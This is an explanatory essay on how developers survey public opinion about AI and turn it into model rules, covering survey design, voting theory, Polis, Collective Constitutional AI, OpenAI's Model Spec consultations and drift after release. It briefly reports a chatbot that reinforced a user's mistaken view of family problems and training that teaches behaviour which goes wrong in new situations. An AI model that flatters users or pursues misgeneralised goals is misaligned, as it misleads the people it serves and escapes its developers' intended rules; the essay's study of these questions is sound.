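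The share of people who express fear of uncontrollable AI varies even more with the question format. It was 6.7% when people had to raise the subject themselves and 27% when they could select it from a list. In June 2026, the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 American adults about several named dangers. Qazinform's *Americans support stronger AI oversight, new survey finds* reports that 87% were concerned about AI helping to develop biological or chemical weapons, and that similar shares were concerned about systems becoming impossible to control and about job losses. Opinion may have shifted in the preceding six months, but probably not enough to explain the difference between 27% and nearly 90%.

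The wording also affected which hopes people reported. Claude asked what AI would do "for you", and 9.4% of interviewees gave answers about solving society's problems, including disease. In the Public Record, people picked their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% chose curing diseases. The gap between these figures doesn't mean that Claude users care less about curing diseases.

The results also depend on which answers count as worry. Anthropic counted anyone who chose at least "somewhat worried", the second of the five points on the scale. The following hypothetical answers from 100 people show that a stricter threshold can change which of two fears is more common, as well as the share of people counted as having each.

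| | Not worried | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Worried at 2 or above | Worried at 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fear | 36 | 24 | 18 | 12 | 10 | 64 | 22 |
| Second fear | 48 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 52 | 30 |

A low threshold can also hide disagreement. Anthropic emphasises that AI does not divide Americans much by party, and in its survey 67% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans were worried about job loss. But in a September 2026 poll for *The Economist*, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*. The questions differ, and opinion may have changed between the two surveys, but Anthropic also notes that people disagreed mainly in how strongly they held their views. It plans to repeat its survey regularly, with the first wave as a baseline.

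### What the margin of error covers

Anthropic gives the Public Record a margin of error of ±0.6 percentage points. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, in which a share $p$ gives a particular answer, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 51,993 people and a share of 50%, this is 0.43 points. The stated margin is wider because the sample was not a simple random one. Statisticians measure the difference with the design effect, which is the square of the ratio between the two margins:

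$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.43}\right)^2 \approx 1.9$$

The survey is therefore only about as precise as a simple random sample of 26,700 people.

Weighting is one reason. YouGov aimed for about 1,000 people in most states regardless of their size, so each Californian had to count for much more than each Alaskan in the national results. When the weights average 1, as Anthropic's do, their design effect is the average of their squares. For example, if a fifth of respondents had a weight of 3 and the rest 0.5, the design effect would be $0.2 \times 9 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 2$.

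A YouGov poll in CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* has 2,064 respondents and a margin of error of ±2.7 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.6. The Public Record has 25 times as many respondents, but its margin is only 4.5 times narrower. The larger sample is more useful for comparing states, although the margin for Wyoming is still ±9.1 points.

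The margins of error of 0.43 and 0.6 points do not account for selection bias, which arises when the people who answer differ from the rest of the population in ways that the weights do not correct. Anthropic weighted its results by state, age, gender, education and ethnicity, but not by use of AI, and people who answer online surveys may well use AI more than others do. If the sample had ten points too many daily users at work and ten points too few non-users, the estimate for job loss would be $0.10 \times (70-54) = 1.6$ points too low. That error is nearly three times the stated margin, and adding another 50,000 people from the same panel would not correct it. Weighting also cannot add people who are never online.

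For the interviews, the formula gives a margin of error of ±0.3 points around the 26.7% who mentioned unreliability, but that margin means little because the interviewees were not a random sample. People who had given up on Claude because of its mistakes were probably less likely to see the invitation or accept it.

Selection can also continue after a study begins, as participants drop out. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) surveyed 2,192 Claude users in March, but only 624 of them answered again in September, according to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026). Diario TI's *Anthropic*, a Spanish-language article, adds that people who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out. Their answers would have been particularly useful for finding out whether using Claude less helped them.

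### When every option is the same

Limited options cause a similar problem when developers collect ratings to train a model. People can express a preference only if the answers they compare differ in a way that matters to them.

*Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of 15,000 people in five countries with the responses of 21 language models. The people's preferences varied considerably more than the models' responses. The usual methods of collecting ratings could not capture this variety because the answers raters chose between were too alike.

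For example, a woman might ask a chatbot what to do about her father, who can no longer live alone. If every answer advises her to respect his independence and compare care homes, a rater who believes that children should take their parents in can only pick the best-worded one. The developer may then conclude that this rater agrees with everyone else. If a model gives the kind of answer the rater would prefer 2% of the time, the chance that at least one of four independent answers is of that kind is $1-0.98^4$, or about 8%. Recruiting raters from more countries would not help much, because they would see the same four answers.

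Zhang, Milli and colleagues instead prompted a model to make its answers differ from one another, and found that this helped training methods learn people's differing preferences much better. They used the technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of nearly 200,000 comparisons by people in the five countries. The technique still requires someone to decide in what ways the answers should differ.

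### The company as interviewer and sponsor

Anthropic chose the interview questions, asked them through its own product, used the same product to code the answers, and published the results. It sells that product and tells the December participants that it will use their responses to improve its models and services.

The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* is mostly admiring, but it points out that the interviewees were active Claude users, that they answered the question about hopes first, and that the interviewer was the company's own AI. Interviewees may have found it awkward to criticise Claude while Claude was interviewing them. The South Korean interviewee addressed the interviewer as the same Claude that had taken the friend's place.

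Anthropic acknowledges that the choice of people and the order of questions may have made answers more positive, but argues that the order cannot fully explain why people who hoped for a benefit also feared the matching harm. If it did, the link should be about equally strong for every pair, but the matching hope and fear occurred together 1.6 to 3 times as often as expected, depending on the pair. This argument is reasonable for the links but not for the totals, because beginning with hopes could still make people mention fewer fears or leave them with less energy to describe them. Hybrid Horizons' *What do you want from AI?* reports that 97.6% of answers about hopes were substantive, compared with 88.1% of answers about concerns.

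A reader of that commentary, who had run large surveys inside other software products, doubted that the conversation made much difference. In the reader's experience, simple open questions also draw intensely personal answers. To test this, a developer could randomly assign users to a plain text box, its own AI interviewer, or an interviewer from an independent organisation, and compare their answers.

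People can describe themselves inaccurately, whoever is asking. In Anthropic's test with professionals, 65% said they mainly used AI to work alongside them and 35% said they mainly handed tasks over to it. In the company's data on Claude conversations, the figures were 47% and 49%. The samples were different, but people may also prefer to think of themselves as collaborating.

YouGov conducted the fieldwork for the Public Record, and there is little sign that Anthropic withheld bad news. The results it published include the 15% figure for trust and the finding that Americans' most popular way of making AI serve humanity was to hold AI companies legally liable for harm (47% put it in their top three). A sponsor can have more influence by choosing what to ask. It could report every answer honestly but never ask questions like those in the CBS News and Verasight polls. CBS News asked why AI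 companies encourage people to use AI, and large majorities thought that gaining power and replacing workers were among the reasons. In the Verasight poll, 43% believed that AI regulations backed by the industry mainly serve to benefit companies, while 9% thought they mainly serve to reduce harm.

Outside researchers can check some of this work. Anthropic released the transcripts of all 1,250 interviews with professionals, so anyone can code them again. Anthropic says it may share responses from interviews after 23 March 2026 with external researchers, subject to participants' choices. It has also let three outside research groups study about 250,000 Claude conversations. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, safety, confidentiality and accuracy, and could not stop them from publishing inconvenient findings. Similar terms would suit outside research on the interviews.

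### What a designer can learn from a ranking of fears

A ranking of public fears can reveal problems that a design team has overlooked, but rarely what to do about them. Job loss is the public's top fear, but a chatbot's rules can't stop an employer from dismissing its translators, so that fear is more relevant to governments and employers.

Designers have more control over cognitive dependency, but the people who worry about it are not always the ones at risk. In the Public Record, about a fifth of those who worried about dependency said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who did not worry. Roughly 11% of Americans were both worried and reliant on AI in this sense, while 15% were reliant but not worried. A setting meant to make users think for themselves would probably miss most of this second group if the developer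 left it off by default.

Breaking results down by people's situation is often more useful than an overall ranking. In the interviews, 24% of teachers reported seeing signs of cognitive atrophy, presumably in their pupils. The figure was 4% among tradespeople, many of whom had used AI to learn by choice. This suggests that a homework tool needs protections that an electrician's reference tool may not.

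The number of people who share a fear is also a poor measure of how serious the harm would be. Only 3% of interviewees mentioned harms to children and other vulnerable groups, but that would be a bad reason for a developer to give those harms low priority.

Some fears about AI conflict. In the interviews, 11.7% of people thought AI was too restricted, while 10.8% worried that it was too permissive or agreeable. One person in the second group said that Claude had reinforced a mistaken view of family problems and should have been more critical. But another user who asked for help with an angry letter to a relative might resent being told to reconsider it. Even if one group were five times as large as the other, it would not follow that the chatbot should treat everyone as the larger group wants.

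To decide how many hints a tutoring program should give before it reveals an answer, a developer could show pupils, parents and teachers several possible replies to the same homework question and ask them to choose, much as OpenAI did with model responses in a survey on its Model Spec. The developer would learn more from these choices than from the 56% who fear dependency, because it can't work out the number of hints from that figure.

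## Turning conflicting answers into rules for a model

Suppose the developer of the tutoring program asks pupils, parents and teachers when the program should reveal an answer, and they disagree. The developer needs an aggregation procedure, which turns many people's differing judgements into one result. The developer then has to word that result as a rule and train a model to follow it. Each step can lose or distort something that people wanted.

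### Why no voting rule is perfect

The developer offers three rules for when the program gives a pupil the answer: whenever the pupil asks, after three hints, or never. Equal numbers of pupils, parents and teachers rank the rules, and everyone within a group ranks them the same way.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils | On request | After hints | Never |
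| Parents | After hints | Never | On request |
| Teachers | Never | On request | After hints |

The teachers' seemingly strange ranking makes sense if they believe that pupils click through hints without reading them. In that case, a program that is going to give the answer might as well give it immediately and explain it properly.

Pupils and teachers prefer "on request" to "after hints", so it wins that vote by two to one. "After hints" beats "never" by the same margin because pupils and parents prefer it. But parents and teachers prefer "never" to "on request". Whichever rule the developer picks, there is another rule that two thirds of the people prefer. This is a voting cycle, which the French mathematician Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. If the developer holds a vote between two rules and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever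 sets the order of the votes decides the result.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that better procedures cannot remove every problem of this kind. He considered procedures that turn individual rankings of three or more options into one ranking for the group, and conditions that seem reasonable to ask of them:

- The procedure gives a complete ranking without cycles, whatever rankings people submit.
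- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts it higher.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- No single person's preferences always determine the group's.

Arrow's theorem is that no procedure satisfies all four conditions. Majority votes between pairs of rules break the first, as the tutoring example shows, and points systems break the third. Suppose three people rank "on request" first, "after hints" second and "never" last, while two people rank "after hints" first, "never" second and "on request" last. With two points for a first place and one for a second, "after hints" beats "on request" by 7 points to 6. If the developer had left "never" off the list, "on request" would have won by three votes to two, even though nobody had changed how they ranked those two rules.

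Under the theorem, some group decisions still have a clear winner. If the teachers had put "after hints" second, everyone's views would fit on a line from lenient to strict, and "after hints" would beat both alternatives. The theorem assumes that people only rank the options. A developer could instead ask how strongly they feel, but it would then have to decide whether one person's 8 out of 10 equals another's. No procedure for combining rankings can keep all four guarantees in every case, so the developer has to give one up, and which one it gives up can change the rule the program gets.

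### Agreement across opinion groups

Majority voting also lets a large group overrule a small one every time. Polis, an online tool for discussions among many people, offers a remedy. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements, and add statements for others to vote on. The software then sorts participants into opinion groups, so that people who vote alike are together. Each statement gets a score called group-aware consensus (GAC), which is the product of the agreement rates in all the groups:

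$$GAC(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

Here $s$ is the statement and $g$ stands for each group in turn. Suppose there are two groups, with 800 and 200 people.

| Statement | Agreement among the 800 | Agreement among the 200 | Agreement overall | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 0.36 |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

Statement A has more supporters, but B has the higher score because most of the smaller group do not agree with A. Group size does not affect the product, so the 200 have as much influence on it as the 800.

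The result depends on how the software draws the groups. If it had put all 1,000 people in one group, A would have won. Because the software groups people by how they vote, the score may also fail to protect people who share a need but not a general outlook. Deaf participants who vote like hearing participants on most statements will be in the same groups as them, and the score will give their votes on captions no extra weight.

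Polis avoids voting cycles by scoring each statement separately, but the winning statements may conflict. For example, people may agree that the tutoring program should answer every question and also that it should make pupils work things out for themselves. Statements so general that hardly anyone could oppose them also have an advantage in the scoring.

### Statements that nobody had proposed

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, uses language models to look for common ground in a small group. Researchers at Google DeepMind presented it in 2024. Each member writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One model drafts many possible statements for the whole group, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members then criticise the winning statement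 in writing, and the system drafts a revised one.

In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. Arrow's theorem still applies, since the system needs a voting rule to choose among its drafts. A draft can also win by being vague, for example if it states only that young people's voices matter.

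The Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT* describes an OpenAI-funded trial of a different way to combine views. The institute asked 500 people, sampled to represent the US population, about divisive subjects such as how a chatbot should respond to someone seeking advice about abortion. Participants judged which values were wiser for each situation, and the institute combined their judgements into a "moral graph", a network in which arrows lead from one value to a wiser one. A value that few people thought of at first can rank highly if others judge it wiser. However, somebody has to word the values and decide which ones participants compare.

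### One default or several

People do not always need to share a rule. Pluralistic alignment aims to build AI systems that serve people with different values, instead of an average person who may not exist. Researchers distinguish three forms of it. If the woman whose father can no longer live alone asked a chatbot for advice, it could present the range of reasonable answers, including a care home and taking her father in. It could adapt to values she mentions, such as a religious duty to her parents. Or it could vary its answers in proportion to how many people hold each one, so that if 70% of the population favoured care homes, 70% of its answers would recommend one. This third form is better suited to simulating public opinion than to giving advice, because chance would determine which answer the woman got.

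The case for several defaults is strongest when an answer affects only the person who asked. If 60% of users want blunt comments on their writing and 40% want gentle ones, any single default will disappoint at least 40%, while two settings could suit everyone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) already separates hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, from defaults such as tone, which they can.

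Offering users several defaults does not help when an answer affects other people. A campaigner might choose a setting that lets a chatbot write messages that exploit individual voters' fears, but the voters would have no say in that choice. A developer also has to choose the starting setting, which many people will never change.

### A constitution from public votes

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model trained on principles from the public. The researchers, who worked at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, believed it was the first such model.

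A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and location. The company's tools did not let the researchers match participants by race. The researchers excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter left out people who may be affected by chatbots without knowing much about them.

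Participants used a version of Polis in which they had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with, including one about protecting free speech and another about prioritising marginalised communities. People in the pilots had often been confused without such examples. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each.

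Huang and colleagues then removed or rewrote statements that were duplicates, offensive, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275. Much of this was tidying, but some of it required judging what a constitution is for. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. The participant may have wanted Anthropic to build one, but the process had no way to pass that suggestion on.

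Polis found two opinion groups, and half the statements scored 0.70 or more. Huang and colleagues accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in the constitution that Anthropic was then using for Claude. They chose this number to keep the two constitutions comparable, not because of anything in the votes. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement would reach if 85% of each group agreed with it. Statements A and B in the earlier example would both have fallen below the cut-off. The researchers acknowledge that they could instead have kept every statement and given each a weight. They published the votes and their code, so anyone can try another cut-off.

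The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them for training. For example, they changed "AI should be respectful" to "Choose the response that is most respectful". They used Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model compares possible answers according to principles like this one, and its choices replace human judgements about which answer is less harmful. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, but otherwise used the same data, settings and random seed.

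### What the public's constitution changed

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality, as STELA's focus groups had, and on answers that are easy to understand and suitable for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused on discouraging bad behaviour.

The two models did almost equally well on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories of a test for social stereotypes. People who talked to both models found them about equally helpful but rated the one with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, by 22 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe the models as equivalent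 in harmlessness too, although the difference was just large enough to be statistically significant.

On a test of political opinions, the public's model was two to three percentage points less representative of Americans than the other model, at every point from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the public's model refusing more often to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their politics, so a model can follow their rules better by matching their opinions less closely.

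The public's model was more willing to answer questions that evidence could settle. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained at length why scientists believe the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But two of the researchers had read both constitutions and written prompts they expected to bring out differences, so such examples don't measure how often the models differ.

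The results are good evidence that replacing a constitution can change a model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model followed the new constitution, so the evidence for that is weaker. They also had only one model for each constitution, so they could not estimate how much two models might differ by chance.

### Ranking answers for OpenAI

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI had about 1,000 people judge examples instead of proposing rules. The participants lived in 19 countries, with a third of the group in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each, and gave reasons. Three of the responses represented different opinions about the best way to answer, and the fourth came from OpenAI's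 GPT-4o. This variety made participants less likely to face a choice between near-identical answers, the problem that Zhang, Milli and colleagues had found in the usual ratings.

The company still chose what to ask about. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI follow-up, lists 12 parts of the Model Spec on which the prompts were based, including those on fairness, empathy, uncertainty, erotica and political manipulation. These are sensible places to look for disagreement, but someone whose main complaint was that chatbots keep lonely people talking for too long might never have seen a prompt about it.

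Participants did not read the Model Spec, so OpenAI compared their views with it by having a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same four responses according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. If agreement means putting two responses in the same order, random guessing would agree 50% of the time. Agreement was particularly high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The largest gaps were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

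The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that another model might read the same sentence differently, and that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced this model. The model may therefore have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people like, regardless of what the Spec required. OpenAI could test this by having the model rank the responses without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the figure would provide little information about the rules.

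An average also doesn't show who disagrees. If everyone disagreed with the ranking one time in five, a few changes to the wording might satisfy most people. But if the same average came from a fifth of participants disagreeing nearly every time, the Spec might suit that group badly.

### What OpenAI adopted and refused

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the rankings into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated one, a reasoning model looked for patterns of disagreement, proposed new wording, and kept the proposals that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher realised that participants would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. But a researcher could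 not read every response from a million participants. The automated method tends to select wording that works on the model doing the ranking, even if a person would read it differently.

OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, also considering safety policy, changes already under way, and whether a model could reliably tell what a user intended. OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others. It says that changes to rules higher in the Spec's order of authority are less likely to succeed. Participants therefore had the least influence over the rules that users cannot change.

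OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, gives the wording of one change that OpenAI adopted. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. The new rule keeps that exception and largely the same principle, but clarifies what "general" means. It allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", including content about a particular politician, party or campaign. A user could therefore ask for a speech supporting a named candidate.

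Participants had less success when they wanted more than a clarification. Many favoured allowing political content tailored to narrower audiences, but OpenAI refused because people might use its models to target individuals on a large scale. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI already intended to move in that direction but postponed the change until it had done more work on safeguards.

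OpenAI has a good reason for refusing tailored political content. A participant who sees a single message to an undecided farmer may find nothing wrong with it, but a rule that allows it would also let a campaign send a million voters a million different messages. The participants had no chance to consider this because they judged each response in isolation. A citizens' jury could have heard from election officials and campaigners before giving its view. The disagreement may therefore reflect how OpenAI asked the question as much as any difference in values.

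OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals, and accepts that its interpretation may not match what they meant. Suppose a participant ranks a blunt reply about astrology last because it is rude. A model might infer that people want chatbots to treat astrology as more credible, and propose that as a rule. The participant would spot the mistake immediately if somebody showed her the rule. A hospital interviewer can check a norm with a patient in a minute by reading it back. Checking proposals with 1,000 people in 19 countries would take more work, but OpenAI could have sent each proposal to a sample of them.

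### Criteria in participants' own words

OpenAI had also asked participants to rate six criteria for a good response to each prompt, from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). Participants could add their own criteria. Hitzig and colleagues published about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, which let readers see why people preferred an answer as well as how they ranked the answers.

Many of the criteria conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to discuss only economics unless the user asked for moral or religious comment, and another was to explain the Islamic context. The researchers therefore used a language model to help make a shorter version that keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. For the Senegal question, these include mentioning the effects on gender equality, so the shorter version goes against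 the preference of those who wanted economics alone.

Some conflicts also remain. In one prompt, a parent asked for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The shorter version requires the chatbot to use a neutral tone and give no personal opinions, but also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. There are good arguments for that affirmation, but a parent from a conservative church is unlikely to consider it neutral.

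To score a response against the full set of criteria, Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion with 16 ratings counts twice as much as one with a single rating and the same average. This is a reasonable precaution against odd individual views, but participants did not see each other's additions, so a new criterion had only its author's rating, however many others would have supported it.

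Hitzig and colleagues then tested the scores on new responses to 140 of the prompts. They asked 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before, to rank three responses to each prompt. Individuals preferred the response with the higher score a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the group's overall ranking better, with about 75% of pairs in the correct order, as one would expect if averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals.

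The researchers ranked the responses for the group by averaging each one's position in people's rankings. This is equivalent to the points system in the tutoring example and has the same weakness. Changing the third response can change which of the other two ranks higher.

### Do models follow the new rules?

A rule that passes all these steps still has to affect what a model does. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested six OpenAI models on 596 short conversations covering 225 specific points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response on a seven-point scale, using the Spec and a note on what compliance meant in that case, and only a 6 or 7 counted as compliance. The compliance rate rose from 72% for GPT-4o, the oldest model, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a later model, scored 87%, but the test is too small to distinguish that from 89%.

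Based on these figures, newer models seem to follow the Spec better, but Guo and Wolfe point out that they judged older models by rules that had changed since OpenAI trained those models. The conversations were also simple, and in none of them did a user try to trick the model. The model that did the grading also got the best score, which may be a coincidence.

The test cannot show whether public input made any difference. It has fewer than three conversations for each point in the Spec, and Guo and Wolfe do not separate rules that changed after the collective alignment study from the rest. A better test would give the same political requests to two versions of a model, one trained on the old wording and one on the new. Since the new wording mostly clarified the old, the difference could be small even if training worked perfectly.

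OpenAI gives several reasons why a model may not match the Spec. The company usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, so training may not have caught up. Training can also accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, or teach behaviour that looks right in the examples but goes wrong in new situations, as the CoinRun agent's did. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, by the research organisation GovAI, finds some evidence from models' behaviour and some about how a developer trains and checks them, but significant gaps in both.

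### Outside input to current behaviour documents

Anthropic used a little of what it learned from the public's constitution in its products. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that it had added a principle from that research on respect for disability rights. Anthropic says it sought comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude on the much longer constitution it published in January 2026. Experts in law or psychology may notice faults that 1,000 members of the public would miss, but their comments don't indicate how many people would accept the document.

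OpenAI has involved more of the public, but the effect is hard to trace. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people whose views "directly informed some modifications" to the February 2025 version, but doesn't identify the modifications. By October 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included a commitment to keeping humanity in control of how AI systems behave, which would take much more than a survey of 1,000 people to fulfil.

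OpenAI also receives suggestions through feedback forms and published criticism, and says that many changes have come from the public. Any employee can comment on the Spec or propose a change, and dozens have written parts of it. According to OpenAI, staff from across the company approve the final text. A participant in the collective alignment study who wanted to change the rule on tailored political content could influence the staff's discussion but had no vote.

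## Keeping people involved after release

Suppose the developer of the tutoring program settles on the rule "after three hints", trains the model to follow it and releases the program in September. By the next summer, the rule may no longer suit the people who agreed to it, even if it hasn't changed. Alignment drift is a growing gap between a system's behaviour and the standard it should meet. It can happen because the system changes, people use it differently, or their values change.

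People who take part in consultations seem to expect this. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes 10 teams that each received $100,000 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. One team, Collective Dialogues, found that an average of 85% of participants supported a clause saying that the chosen policy should be "updated regularly as new issues arise". The clause is easy to support because it doesn't mention a timetable or a cost.

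### How drift starts and who notices it

A system can change when its developer replaces the language model inside it. The new model might follow the same written rule but give hints that nearly reveal the answer. The clearest signal is a difference between the two versions' replies to the same questions. A school may not know that the model has changed, but the developer can find these differences before release if it keeps a set of test questions and runs both versions on them.

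A change in how people use a model can cause drift even if the model behaves as before. Pupils might start using a program meant for weekly homework to revise the night before an exam, when they have no time for three hints on every topic. The developer's records would show longer sessions at later hours, but pupils and teachers would probably notice the change first and would know the reason. Anthropic says it regularly updates its usage policy and its methods of detecting misuse based on how people use its models. Usage records contain little about indirect stakeholders, such as a pupil without the program whose essay now looks weak beside her classmates'.

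The sign of a change in values is that similar people judge the same reply differently from before. Test questions and usage records will not reveal such a change. Parents who liked the three hints in September may think by June that their children rely on the program too much. Teachers and parents' associations are likely to hear this first. The developer will find out only by asking again or receiving a complaint.

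Any of these changes can increase complaints. If complaints about the program double from 40 to 80 a month, the developer should first check whether the number of pupils has doubled too. If it hasn't, the developer can run the old and new versions on the same questions, then compare what pupils ask now with what they asked last year. If neither comparison explains the increase, the developer can show parents some of last year's replies to see whether parents now judge them more harshly.

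### From a complaint to a new rule

Suppose the mother of a dyslexic girl complains that her daughter needs 20 minutes to read the three hints. A staff member records the complaint, gives the mother a date for a reply, and finds that the program followed its rule. Training the program to follow the rule more reliably wouldn't help, so the staff member sends the complaint to the people who maintain the rules.

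They find only four similar complaints, which could mean the problem is rare or few families thought to complain. They interview 12 pupils with reading difficulties and learn that most of them want to hear the hints, not get the answer sooner. The developer drafts a rule that the program should offer to read hints aloud and shorten them on request. When it tests the new wording on 500 stored conversations, it finds that the model also shortens hints for pupils who wanted more detail, so it corrects the wording.

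After the update, the developer publishes the old rule, the new one and the reason for the change. It also writes to the mother, and three months later asks her and the 12 pupils whether the change has helped. If it had refused to change the rule, it would have owed her a reason and the name of someone outside the product team she could appeal to.

Incident reviews also need to establish whether a system met its requirements. Suppose the hospital's X-ray software misses a collapsed lung and the patient nearly dies. The hospital requires the software to find 95% of collapsed lungs, so it should expect the software to miss up to one in 20. If the software has been finding 90%, the hospital needs to repair or replace it. If it has been finding 96%, it has met the requirement, and the review should reconsider whether 95% is high enough.

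Many existing channels are designed for reporting faults. Anthropic gives users an email address for reporting safety problems, including "jailbreaks" (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). Its employees can use an emergency alert system, a forum for general concerns, or an anonymous channel for possible breaches of its safety commitments. Someone who thinks a rule itself is wrong needs a channel for dissent of the kind Dobbe and colleagues recommend.

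Any complaints channel also depends on people knowing that a system has affected them, so the hospital would have to tell patients that it uses software to order the queue.

### Asking permission first

Hodel and Kotut (2025), in *AI Has No Rights*, propose that AI systems should affect only people who have explicitly approved them. Before using a system, its operator would write an alignment statement covering its purpose, data and energy use, how the operator aligned it, whom it is likely to affect, and the risks and benefits for them. An approval statement would then record who agreed, what information they received, how the operator paid them for the effort of understanding it, and when their approval expires.

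People could complain if a system affected them without their approval, or in a way that did not match what they had approved. A complaint could lead to fines, changes to the system or a halt to its use. The operator could respond by changing the system's behaviour or whom it affects, or by seeking approval for a combination of systems with different values. Hodel and Kotut suggest that a merely political or aesthetic objection might not be enough to justify a complaint.

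One example is a teacher who wants a language model to write quizzes, grade essays and help pupils look things up. Parents and school administrators approve it for one school year. If parents later discover that the information about the model's environmental impact was wrong, the teacher stops using it. She can also complain to the company that supplied the model, because she is a stakeholder in its system as well as the operator of her own. The complaint can thus reach the company that made the false statement, even though the parents might never have found that company themselves.

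Getting everyone's approval would be hard even in one classroom. Hodel and Kotut also suggest an approval score, the share of affected people who approve. But 90% approval for the X-ray software might come entirely from patients whom it moves up the queue or leaves in place, while the other 10% wait longer and object. The objectors couldn't opt out individually, because each person's wait depends on where the software puts everyone else.

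Hodel and Kotut acknowledge that their ideal is "practically infeasible" and present it as a way to rethink regulation. The expiry date is easier to adopt than the rest, because a developer could put expiry dates on its most disputed defaults without seeking everyone's permission for the whole system. If a rule expires each July, the developer has to ask again to keep it, instead of keeping it until somebody objects successfully.

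### How often to ask

Many of the teams that OpenAI funded found that public opinion changed frequently, "even day-to-day". OpenAI suggests that consultations may need to be frequent enough to detect meaningful changes and thorough enough to capture values that rarely change. OpenAI doesn't report sample sizes or how large the daily changes were, so some of them could be noise.

Two random samples from the same population will usually give different results even if nobody has changed their mind. If each wave of a survey has $n$ people and a share $p$ gives a particular answer, 95% of the differences that arise by chance will be smaller than

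$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table gives this threshold for a share of 50%. If the real shift equals the threshold, the measured shift will exceed it only about half the time, so the last column gives the real shift that a survey would detect four times in five.

| People in each wave | Threshold for noise | Shift detected four times in five |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.9 points | 19.8 points |
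| 1,000 | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 5,000 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |

If a team questioned 100 different people each day, the results for about half of all pairs of days would differ by five percentage points or more through chance alone. If the team compared two days on 20 unrelated questions, it would also have a 64% chance of finding at least one shift that was significant at the 5% level, even if opinions had not changed. Non-random samples add further differences, for example if more people with full-time jobs answer at weekends.

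People with no settled view on a question may also answer it differently at different times without having changed their minds. The political scientist Philip Converse argued this in 1964 about Americans whose answers to policy questions varied between interviews. Some of the shifts the teams found may still have been real, particularly if participants had just heard new arguments. Chance would be very unlikely to produce a 20-point change between two random samples of 1,000 people. Even so, reports of daily change are a better reason to ask the same people twice than to rewrite rules every day.

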